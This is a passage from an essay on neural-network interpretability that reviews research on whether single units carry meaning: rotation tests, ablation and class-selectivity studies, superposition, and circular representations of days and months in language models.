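A line of code such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight specifies how strongly one activation affects another, so a researcher can interpret the weight only after interpreting the activations. But activation vectors have thousands of dimensions, so the problem of high dimensionality returns. Olah therefore wants to split activations into separate parts, as a program's memory is split into variables. Researchers can avoid interpreting activations only in a few special kinds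 of network, whose operations they can describe entirely in terms of inputs and outputs.

This argument doesn't depend on the weakness of spatial intuition, because a person who could picture 4,096 dimensions would still face 10^94 prompts. Its weakest step is the analogy with programs. People design programs to have variables, but nothing guarantees that training produces activations that separate into independent parts. Olah assumes that they do separate and calls the note an informal account of intuitions. The argument also still depends on human limits, since the parts have to be ones that people can understand.

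Even if the argument succeeds, it justifies only breaking a network into parts. Those parts could be units or other directions, and Olah compares both to a program's variables. Olah also accepts that researchers might be able to reverse engineer a network whose individual units make no sense, though it would be much harder. To justify choosing units, the argument needs the privileged basis. If the nonlinearity encourages a network to line features up with units, human concepts should match units better than they match random directions.

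### Rotating the axes

Two groups had already tested this prediction and reached opposite conclusions. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that gave the highest values for individual units and for random directions. They did this in AlexNet and in a network trained on handwritten digits, and judged the results by eye. In the digit network, one unit's top images shared a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction's top images shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for a random direction also seemed to belong together. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that information about meaning lies in the whole space rather than in individual units.

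Szegedy and colleagues did not count how many units or directions were interpretable, so they could have missed a moderate difference between the two. The digits were also an easy case, because several rows of top images consist mostly of a single digit, and any description of a stroke in that digit will fit nearly the whole row. Szegedy and colleagues themselves caution that looking at top images does not explain what happens on other inputs.

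Bau and colleagues scored each unit over the whole data set, so they could count the concepts that units matched. In a version of AlexNet trained to recognize places, they applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, which replaced the units' axes with 256 new perpendicular ones. If the next layer's weights undo the rotation, the network gives exactly the same outputs. The rotated axes matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units, whereas they should have matched about as many if units were no better than other directions. Partial rotations caused smaller drops.

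*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer paper on the same method, reports ten random rotations of each of two more AlexNets, one trained on places and one on objects. The number of matched concepts fell in both. The researchers also tested whether the later layers need the original axes. They kept the earlier layers fixed and retrained the later ones from scratch, on either the normal activations or rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9% with the normal activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The later layers could therefore reach almost the same accuracy using axes that matched far fewer human concepts.

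The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. After the rotation, a fifth as many concepts still had a matching axis, so someone looking through random directions would find some that make sense. Top images also make random directions look more interpretable than they are. The longer paper describes a rotated axis whose top images look like a very consistent set of heads, although the axis scores lower over the whole data set than the best single unit. *Feature Visualization* also reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do.

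Bau and colleagues had the better test, and it supports the privileged basis in AlexNet. However, it compares units with random directions, which are a weak baseline. In a layer of 256 units, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/16 with any given direction, including one that represents a concept. If a concept is spread equally over four units, each of those units has a cosine of 1/2 with the concept's direction, eight times the typical value for a random direction. Units would therefore match concepts better than random directions do even if no concept had a unit to itself. The rotation test is good evidence that the units' axes are special, but it can't show that they are the best directions to study.

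### Units are free to find

Units are also more practical to study. A network has a fixed list of them and already computes their values. Bau and colleagues could score all 256 units in a layer against all 1,197 concepts, which takes about 306,000 comparisons. No comparable list of directions exists, and *Feature Visualization* reports having "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". Researchers can train a classifier to find a direction for a particular concept, but they must first choose the concept and collect labelled examples.

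Units are also easy to refer to. *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In* discuss the same cat-and-car unit, and anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can find it as unit 55 in layer mixed4e. To share an arbitrary direction, a researcher would have to publish a weight for every unit in the layer.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call individual neurons "the atomic level of representation" in a network, so it seems natural to ask whether each one stands for something. They compare this to an old idea in neuroscience that some brain cells fire only for one very specific concept, such as a person's grandmother. Neurons are atomic in that the network computes each one separately, but that doesn't necessarily make them the smallest units of meaning.

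These advantages shrink as models grow. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 units, few enough that a team could go through them one by one. Davies and Khakzar point out that models with billions of weights have millions of units, and that there is no generally accepted way to choose which to study. Parker warns neuroscientists that convenience can't justify leaving out the parts of a system they can't examine, and the same applies to neural networks.

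### How much does comfort explain?

Leavitt and Morcos's suggestion about comfort is based on argument, not on a test of researchers. It is compatible with the other explanations, since a unit may be convenient partly because one number is comfortable to think about. Still, the history gives some indirect evidence about how much each explanation accounts for the choice of single units.

Researchers probably didn't start explaining single units because of the technical case for them. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues gave researchers a reason to doubt that units were special, and in 2017 Bau and colleagues still described that doubt as the default assumption. Yet Leavitt and Morcos cite a series of single-unit studies from 2015 and 2016. Olah's argument appeared in 2022, and although Olah presents it as a personal motivation for the work, that is weak evidence of why others chose units years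 earlier. Inherited methods, convenience and comfort fit the timing better.

Comfort with single coordinates explains less well why researchers used units in some cases and not in others. In 2013 researchers were already finding meaning in directions among word embeddings, and Szegedy and colleagues remarked that the individual coordinates of an embedding were unlikely to have any, because rotating the space makes no difference. A single coordinate of an embedding is just as low-dimensional as a unit in AlexNet, so if comfort had been the main influence, researchers should have been equally drawn to both. That they weren't suggests they paid some attention to the architecture, even before "privileged basis" was a settled term.

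Researchers moved beyond single cells and units as their tools improved, which also suggests that the earlier focus had a lot to do with the methods available. Neuroscientists began studying populations of cells once they could record many together, although people had presumably become no better at picturing thousands of dimensions. In machine learning, Davies and Khakzar describe classifiers trained on whole activation vectors as one of the most popular approaches by 2024. Many of these classifiers are linear, so they find directions rather than units.

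But neither field gave up low-dimensional explanations. Vaccari and colleagues report that neuroscientists now describe the motor cortex using low-dimensional patterns across many cells, and a linear classifier for one concept reduces a whole activation vector to a single number. It is therefore plausible that researchers generally prefer a few numbers to thousands, though these explanations may also reflect real structure in brains and networks. There is much less support for the idea that this preference led researchers to choose single units. Inherited methods, the architecture and convenience explain that choice better.

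## Do networks rely on the units that are easiest to describe?

Researchers may have chosen single units out of habit and convenience and still have been right about them. Suppose the images that give a unit its highest values all show cats. A researcher might conclude that the unit detects cats, and that the network uses it to recognize cats. Either conclusion could be wrong. The second can be false even if the first is true, because a network can compute a value that has little influence on its answers.

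### From top examples to a description

Leavitt and Morcos retell a thought experiment by the machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár about a unit that responds to Gaussian noise, which looks like television static. Feature visualization, which adjusts an image's pixels to raise a unit's value, may produce a plain grey square for this unit.

The geometry of the Gaussian explains how this could happen. Suppose a mid-grey pixel has the value 0, and the unit's activation rises with an image's probability density under Gaussian noise. In the 10,000 dimensions of a 100-by-100-pixel image, nearly all static lies far from the origin, but the grey square is at the origin, where the density is highest. If the procedure starts from random noise, it starts from the kind of image the unit responds to, and every step moves the pixels closer to grey. The grey square does maximize the unit, but it looks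 nothing like the inputs that activate the unit in practice.

Researchers can avoid this problem by looking at real examples instead of generated ones, but then the description depends on which examples they search. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the apparent meaning of a unit in BERT, a language model, changed with the dataset they searched for the sentences that activated it most.

Even with a good dataset, the top examples are only a small part of what a unit responds to. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured this in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* by setting each unit of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn. For each of 50,000 test images, they recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They then ranked the images by the unit's value on each and added up the sizes of the changes, starting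 from the highest value.

| Images included, from the highest value down | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last group of layers | Share of effect, all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

On average, each of the top 15 images has more than eight times the effect of a typical image, but there are too few of them to account for much of what the unit does. At least one published method for describing units uses only those 15.

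The sizes in the table count helpful and harmful changes alike, so some of the effect at lower values may be noise that cancels out over many images. The table also doesn't show whether a unit means something different at lower values. Oikarinen and Weng found examples of both. One unit in the last group of layers responded to different kinds of bird at different values. Another responded to snow and skiing at its highest values and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A label based on the top images would be incomplete for the bird unit and would leave out the snow unit's response to dog-like animals entirely.

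Their remedy is to describe a unit by a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to predict its value on all images instead of just those where the value is highest. One description begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. It predicts the unit's behaviour better than a single word does, but is longer and harder to remember.

### Are selective units more important?

Suppose the description of a unit is correct. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether image classifiers depend most on the units with the clearest preferences. They measured preference by class selectivity, where a class is one of the categories the network has to tell apart:

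selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average value for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. Selectivity is 0 for a unit with the same average for every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one class.

A highly selective unit can carry little information. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for only one class has a selectivity of 1 and provides 0.47 bits of information about the class. A unit that is on for only five classes provides more information, a full bit, although its selectivity is just 0.38. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with a measure of information in place of selectivity, and got similar results.

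The researchers studied three networks: a small one that recognized handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, one with 11 convolutional layers that sorted the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and a 50-layer convolutional network that classified the larger photographs of ImageNet. In the two convolutional networks, they treated each feature map (one filter's outputs at every position in the image) as a single unit. They set each unit to zero and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

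Removing selective units did not consistently do more damage than removing others, though it should have if the networks had depended mostly on selective units. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

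Most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from its early layers. Early layers tend to detect general features, such as edges, which occur in images of every class. An edge detector therefore has low class selectivity, but it is easy to describe. The important units in those layers could have been simple ones that the selectivity index wasn't designed to pick out.

Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that memorized more depended more on individual units. They trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing them. As they removed units, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. They also trained 200 networks of the same design on the true CIFAR-10 labels. The five that did best on new images withstood the loss of units better than the five that did worst.

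### When removing one unit changes nothing

Removing units one at a time can make an important unit look useless. Suppose units A, B and C each output 1 for a cat image and 0 for any other image, and the network answers "cat" if their sum is at least 2. A cat image gives (1, 1, 1). Setting A to zero gives (0, 1, 1), which adds up to 2, so the answer is still "cat". Images without cats give (0, 0, 0) with or without A. The same is true of B and C, so removing any one unit changes no answers. Removing both A and B reduces the sum for a cat image to 1, so the network misses every cat.

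All three units have a selectivity of 1, and the network relies entirely on them. But removing them one at a time would make each seem unimportant.

To deal with this kind of redundancy, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, ranked units by selectivity or by information about the class, then removed more and more of them from one end of the ranking. They did this in fully connected networks trained on MNIST, small images of clothing or CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 networks for each setting. Unlike the index above, their selectivity measure compares the distribution of a unit's values for its most distinctive class with the distribution for all images.

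When they ranked all the units in a network together, they agreed with Morcos and colleagues that selective units were not the important ones. But when they ranked each layer separately in ReLU networks, removing the selective units generally did more damage than removing units at random. The two results are compatible because the layers differ. In the digit networks, second-layer units were more selective than first-layer units but also more redundant, so the network could lose them with less damage. Ranking both layers together therefore made selective units look unimportant, even though the more selective units within each layer tended to matter more. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

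The CIFAR-10 networks show how much redundancy can vary between layers. About 70 of the 250 units in the third hidden layer were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, and removing the other 180 made almost no difference. In the fourth hidden layer, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 units to destroy the network's ability to classify, yet 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy.

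Simpson's paradox can't fully explain the earlier results, because Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately and found a negative relationship between selectivity and importance in early layers and none in later ones. Batch normalization, a step that rescales each unit's values during training, may also matter. The convolutional networks used it, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in their own networks with batch normalization. The relationship was also weak in networks that used a smoother nonlinearity, the sigmoid, instead of the ReLU. Selectivity seems to be a reasonable guide to importance only in some networks, depending on details of the architecture.

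Overall accuracy can hide damage too. In a network with 100 equally common classes, losing one class completely lowers overall accuracy by only one percentage point. In an experiment on AlexNet described by Amjad and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues (2018) removed the ten units in one layer that were most informative about a given class. The probability of detecting that class fell by more than 40% on average, though removing individual units had little effect on overall accuracy. However, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out that the class whose accuracy fell was not always the one the removed unit was selective for. Accuracy on other classes sometimes rose, offsetting the loss.

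### The sentiment unit and other language units

The sentiment unit found by Radford and colleagues classified film reviews almost as well as all 4,096 units together, which seemed a strong case for single units. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested how well the other 4,095 units could classify reviews without it. They trained new classifiers on different sets of units from the same language model and tested them on four collections of reviews: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), short Rotten Tomatoes reviews, Amazon customer reviews and full-length IMDB reviews.

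| Units available to the classifier | SST | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Without the sentiment unit, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on three collections and rose slightly on the fourth, so the other units must carry plenty of information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them did better than the sentiment unit alone. The sentiment unit is still remarkable, because it is one unit and those classifiers each had 100. If sentiment were spread evenly over all the units, no single one should come close to 88% accuracy.

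Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit only from the classifier's inputs and left the language model as it was. Their results show that a classifier using the model's activations doesn't need the unit, but not whether the model needs it to predict text. Leavitt and Morcos therefore overstate the result when they cite the study as evidence that ablating the unit has minimal impact on the network's ability to detect sentiment. Radford and colleagues had better evidence about the unit's role in the model, since fixing its value changed the sentiment of the reviews the model wrote. The unit can therefore influence the output, though other units might have the same effect if it were missing.

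Later language models also have a simple signal for sentiment, but not necessarily in one unit. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of models, and that changing the activations along it affects the models' behavior.

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) removed units from trained language systems, mainly translation models with about 2,000 units. They trained several models on different data and looked for units that behaved alike in more than one model, reasoning that a unit that keeps reappearing probably does something useful. They measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the 50 units with the closest match in another model lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, while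 removing the 50 with the weakest match lowered it by 0.5 points.

Leavitt and Morcos describe the study as showing that units selective for linguistic features matter more than less selective ones. But the study ranked units by how consistently they reappeared across models, not by how easily they can be described, and a unit could reappear in every model without making sense to anyone.

Another ranking by Dalvi and colleagues is closer to the question. They trained a classifier to recognize parts of speech from the units' values, then ranked the units by the size of their weights in it. Removing the top units in this ranking hurt translation less than removing the units that reappeared across models, but more than removing those with the weakest match in other models. Without a comparison with removing random units, it is hard to tell whether the part-of-speech units mattered more than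 average.

Some units were both easy to describe and important. Units that track a word's position in the sentence were near the top of both rankings, and word position matters in translation. Other units were easy to describe but not clearly important, such as one whose ten most activating words were nine names of months and "presidential".

The evidence from language is therefore more favourable to single units than that from image classifiers, but not by as much as the 15 to 20 points suggest. The language models were also LSTMs, an older design than the transformer, so we need more recent experiments to tell how often a few units are enough in current language models.

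### Training networks to be less selective

Removing a selective unit from a trained network can't show whether training had to produce such a unit, because the other weights adjusted to it during training. If removing it hurts performance, this particular network came to depend on it, but a network trained without such units might perform just as well with a different solution. If removing it does no damage, the reason may be redundancy, as in the vote on cats.

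Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. A network normally learns by adjusting its weights to reduce the cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. They added a second term:

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

The selectivity index is the one Morcos and colleagues used, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Leavitt and Morcos averaged it over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units wouldn't dominate. The parameter α controls how strongly the new term affects training. When α is −1, the mean selectivity is added to the loss, so training tends to reduce selectivity, while a positive α tends to increase it. Leavitt and Morcos exempted the output layer because its units must be class-selective for the network to give an answer.

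They trained 20 networks from different random starting points for each value of α, using three combinations of network and dataset. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, mean selectivity was 0.35 without the extra term, and accuracy on test images was 51.57%. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. With α at −3, selectivity was 0.12, about a third of its normal level, and accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the ordinary networks. Accuracy fell below the ordinary networks' level only when selectivity was below about 0.10.

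The other two networks did not become more accurate when selectivity fell, but they lost little accuracy. ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, kept its full accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and lost about 2% when it fell by a factor of 20. A network similar to VGG16, also trained on CIFAR-10, lost 0.5% when selectivity fell by a factor of 5 and about 1% when it fell by a factor of 10.

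Increasing selectivity was much more harmful. ResNet18's accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest positive α that Leavitt and Morcos tried, and was down to about 25% at α = 5. They checked whether units had become selective by being inactive for most images, and found that most units were still active for at least 80% of the images.

The penalty on selectivity may have helped ResNet18 do better on new images by making it harder to fit the training images too closely, as many kinds of penalty do. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that selectivity was holding the network back. The evidence is stronger that networks can do without most of their class selectivity, because that conclusion depends only on networks staying accurate with much less of it, not on why ResNet18 improved.

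However, a network could satisfy the penalty without really changing. It could keep the same class information but move it from single units to combinations of units, which the index doesn't measure. It could also add a constant to a unit's values. A unit that averages 3 for its preferred class and 1 for the rest has a selectivity of 0.5. If every value rises by 10, the selectivity falls to 0.08, even though the unit separates the classes exactly as well as before.

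In one of two checks for hidden selectivity, Leavitt and Morcos compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which is unaffected by rotations, stretches and added constants. If the penalty had caused only changes like these, low-selectivity networks should have resembled ordinary networks about as closely as they resembled one another. Instead, they were less similar to ordinary networks than to one another at every penalty strength except the weakest one in ResNet18. The penalty therefore did more than move selectivity around, though such movement could still explain some of the fall in the index.

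For the second check, they searched for the combination of units with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, which supports the result of the first check. But it was always higher than the selectivity of single units, and in the last two convolutional layers it hardly fell at all. Near the output, the networks still had combinations of units that separated one class from the others, even when few single units did.

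In a follow-up study, they found that networks trained to have lower class selectivity also coped better with naturalistic corruptions of the images.

### A fairer test of units against directions

These experiments show that class selectivity is a poor guide to which units an image classifier needs. They are weaker evidence about whether researchers should study single units, because a unit can be easy to describe in other ways. Olah and colleagues' curve detectors respond to a simple shape that appears in many kinds of object, so they could have low class selectivity and still be both understandable and important. Leavitt and Morcos cite a similar result from Ukita (2018), in which removing the units that most strongly preferred edges at a particular angle reduced accuracy more than removing those with weak preferences. Nobody in these studies trained a language model to have less selective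 units, and Leavitt and Morcos limit their conclusions to convolutional image classifiers.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos improve a hypothesis in stages to arrive at a test that covers features as well as classes. They start with the claim that feature-selective units are "the foundation" of how networks function, which is too vague to test. A slightly better version predicts that if feature selectivity is important, networks should contain feature-selective units. That could turn out false, but finding such units wouldn't show that the network uses them, and some might appear by chance. The next version predicts that removing these units will reduce accuracy, which is at least a claim about cause and effect.

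The strongest version of the claim that networks rely on easily described units predicts which images a network should do worse on when a unit is removed, and by how much. If a network needs its curve-selective units, removing one should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, and removing a more selective unit should reduce it more. If the network relies more on combinations of units, removing a direction that represents curves across many units should reduce accuracy more than removing any single unit.

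This is a much better test than finding and naming a unit, but the comparison isn't quite fair. A search over all directions includes the single units, so it will always find a direction at least as selective as the best unit in the data searched. Researchers would need to choose the direction using one set of images and measure the damage on another. They would also need to remove random directions that carry a similar amount of activity, to check that the damage doesn't just come from disturbing more of the network.

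Redundancy causes a more basic problem. In the vote on cats, the direction A + B + C carries the whole signal. Removing that direction turns the activation vector (1, 1, 1) into (0, 0, 0), and the network misses every cat, whereas removing any one unit does not change its output. By the proposed criterion, this network relies on a combination of units, even though each unit is a perfect cat detector. A population code, in which no unit means much by itself, could produce the same result. To distinguish redundant detectors from a population code, researchers would also have to measure how selective each unit is and remove units in groups.

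## What can a group of units represent that no single unit shows?

A population code is information that a group of units carries jointly and that cannot be read from any one of them. Two units are enough to form such a code, though large networks may contain codes spread over thousands.

### Sums, agreements and circles

Take again the three inputs that gave units A and B the values (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). Suppose the layer stores a concept of strength c equally in both units, and a distractor of strength t with opposite signs:

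A = c + t
B = c − t

All three inputs then contain the concept at the same strength, 2, while the distractor changes from 1 to −1 to 0. Someone who watched only unit A would see 3, 1 and 2, and might conclude that the concept was changing in strength. Adding the units gives 2c whatever the distractor's value, so the direction A + B recovers the concept exactly. If c and t vary independently and by equal amounts, each unit alone accounts for only half the variance in c.

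*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this situation as a 45-degree rotation. Two concepts that could each have had their own unit now share both units, but their directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. Each unit is polysemantic only because the concepts' directions don't line up with the unit axes.

Two units can together determine an input's class even when no weighted sum of them separates the classes. Suppose units A and B are each either 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common, and an input belongs to a class if the two units agree. Knowing either value alone leaves the chance of agreement at 50%, but knowing both determines the class. For any choice of weights, the weighted sums at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as those at (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the agreeing pairs can't both lie on one side of a threshold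 while the disagreeing pairs both lie on the other.

This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, and adding one unit solves it. Let C = ReLU(A + B − 1), which is 1 only when A and B are both 1. Then 1 − A − B + 2C equals 1 when A and B agree and 0 when they don't. Miller and Fusi (2013) give the same argument for brain cells. A cell that adds up its inputs can't signal that two pictures form a matching pair if each input cell responds to a single picture. It can with one extra input cell that tells the second pictures apart only after one particular first picture. Such a cell would look odd if studied alone. C, for instance, outputs 0 when A and B are both 0, even though they agree.

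The days of the week show a different problem. Place them at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday:

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. The second has a different value for each day, so it could identify the day, but it puts the days out of order and spaces them unevenly. Monday falls midway between Thursday and Friday, and Tuesday is four times as far from Monday as from Wednesday. With both coordinates, neighbouring days are all the same distance apart, and moving one day forward is always the same 51-degree rotation.

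### Storing more concepts than units

In superposition, a layer stores more concepts than it has units, so the directions that represent them cannot all be perpendicular. Shi and colleagues work through an example with three concepts in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to one another, so the cosine between any two directions is −0.5. If only one concept is present, at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. But if all three concepts are present equally, they cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), as if none were present, so the scheme works only if concepts seldom occur together.

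The same trade-off applies in a large layer. Suppose the activation vector is a sum of directions of length 1, each multiplied by the strength f of its concept. Reading along the direction of concept *i* gives

reading = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ · cos(i, j)

where the sum runs over the other concepts present. For random directions in *d* dimensions, each cosine has a typical size of 1/√d and is as likely to be negative as positive. If *k* other concepts are present at strength 1, their squared contributions add up to about k/d, so the noise has a typical size of √(k/d). With 50 other concepts and 4,096 units, that is 0.11, compared with a signal of 1.

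A single unit gives a much worse reading. Each direction has a weight of about 1/64 on each of the 4,096 units, so a concept's presence changes a unit's value by about 0.016, while the 50 other concepts together change it by about 0.11. The full readout multiplies every unit's value by the concept's weight on that unit and adds up the products. The concept's 4,096 contributions all have the same sign and add up to 1, while the other concepts' contributions mostly cancel.

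Suppose a readout counts a concept as present if its reading is above 0.5. With noise of 0.11, it wrongly counts an absent concept as present about three times in a million. With 500 other concepts present, the noise rises to 0.35 and the error rate to about 8%. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model, so any value for *k*, the number present at once, is a guess.

Other analyses support the estimate. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) derives a variance of (K + 1)/d for reading one of K active directions whose lengths also vary at random. With 51 active directions, this gives noise of 0.113. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) finds the same square-root relationship. Even if the noise is small enough for one readout, it may still be a problem for a network that computes with the results. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026)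 argues that such a network must correct for this noise, and can do so only by responding differently to directions that represent concepts than to other directions.

Choosing the directions more carefully would hardly reduce the average overlap. Shi and colleagues review a lower bound that applies to any arrangement of directions. For 100,000 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine must be at least 0.0153, and random directions already achieve 0.0156. A network can do much better only by exploiting which concepts occur together.

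### When overlap helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that small networks do take advantage of this. They took passages from Wikipedia articles and recorded, as a list of zeros and ones, which of the 10,000 most frequent words appeared in each passage, excluding words like "the". Then they trained a network to compress each list into far fewer numbers and reconstruct it. Each concept was a word, so the researchers knew every concept in advance, which isn't the case with a language model.

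The network gave overlapping directions to words that often appear together. "December", for example, added to the reading for "Christmas", making it more accurate when both words were present. When a passage mentioned all the months, their contributions to "Christmas" almost cancelled, so the network didn't wrongly output the word. The effect was stronger for words associated with the Beatles. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only input word, but it did better in context for 81% of the test passages that contained the word. In similar passages without the word, a negative constant and a ReLU suppressed the false positive.

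The estimate of √(k/d) therefore doesn't apply to concepts that tend to occur together, because their overlaps aren't random and can carry evidence. Because of these overlaps, a concept's reading can also depend on the rest of the passage, even when it is taken along exactly the right direction. Prieto and colleagues note that their network is much simpler than a language model, and that they can't yet predict in general when overlap will help and when the network will filter it out.

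Their network also arranged the twelve months in a circle. January appears more often with December and February than with August, and a few directions that capture this pattern are enough to produce the circle. Networks trained to add numbers on a clock face also develop circles, even when no numbers occur together more often than others, because the sine and cosine of an angle are useful for that calculation.

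### Circles of days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circles like these in language models (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2025). They started with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One direction can't represent a whole circle, so an autoencoder tends to cover the circle with several similar directions. Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results using PCA.

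In GPT-2 small, one group represented the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component tracked how strongly the group activated, so the full shape was more like a cone.

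Any two directions span a plane, so the researchers needed a way to tell when a two-dimensional feature is more than two one-dimensional features side by side. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes does either of two things:

- It splits the feature into two statistically independent parts. Latitude and longitude might be an example, if knowing one tells you nothing about the other.
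- It makes the feature a mixture of parts that never occur together, such as a separate direction for each breed of dog.

A multidimensional feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can separate it into independent parts or into a mixture with a lower-dimensional component. A continuous circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other and no straight line contains more than two of its points.

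Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored each group by how closely it fit. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the group for days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Months dropped to 105th when the scores were combined differently. The scores can help to find candidates, but someone still had to look at the plots to recognize the days, months and years.

A circle in a plot might have no effect on what the model does. GPT-2 has the circles, but in calendar arithmetic it got only 8 of 49 questions right about days and 10 of 144 about months, about as many as guessing would. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. Engels and colleagues therefore tested Mistral and Llama on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

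Researchers trained a linear probe to map a model's activations for a day of the week, reduced to their top five principal components, onto a circle. They then moved the point on the circle from one day to another, such as from Monday to Thursday, and set the rest of the activation vector to its average over all the prompts, which removed any other information about the specific day. In early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as copying in the entire vector from a Thursday prompt, so a position in a plane held nearly all the information about the day that the model needed for this task.

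The probe had a lot of freedom to fit a circle to only seven days, so two other tests are more convincing. In one, the researchers intervened on the plane found by the autoencoder, which had not been trained to look for a circle, and the effect was only somewhat weaker. In the other, they placed the point all over the plane, including where no day lies. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as it should if the angle represents the day. These tests show that the models use the day's position, but they don't show that the models add days by rotating it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B does such sums with its base-10 features for ordinary numbers.

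It is also unclear whether positions between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day's activation slightly towards the previous and next day, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, but found them small. Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had a similar effect. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

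Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Seven exact points would not be irreducible under the strict definition, because a line through any two of them misses the other five. Showing the calendar order still takes two coordinates, so the finding doesn't show that a single unit or direction is enough. Given the finding, though, researchers shouldn't assume that every point on a circle stands for something.

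The same study gives a practical reason to look at the days together. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were so scattered that the clusters for different days overlapped. The researchers then swapped all seven days into the same passage and found that the preceding words mostly shifted the whole circle without rotating it. After they subtracted this shift, the scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, and seven clear clusters appeared.

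### Mixed selectivity

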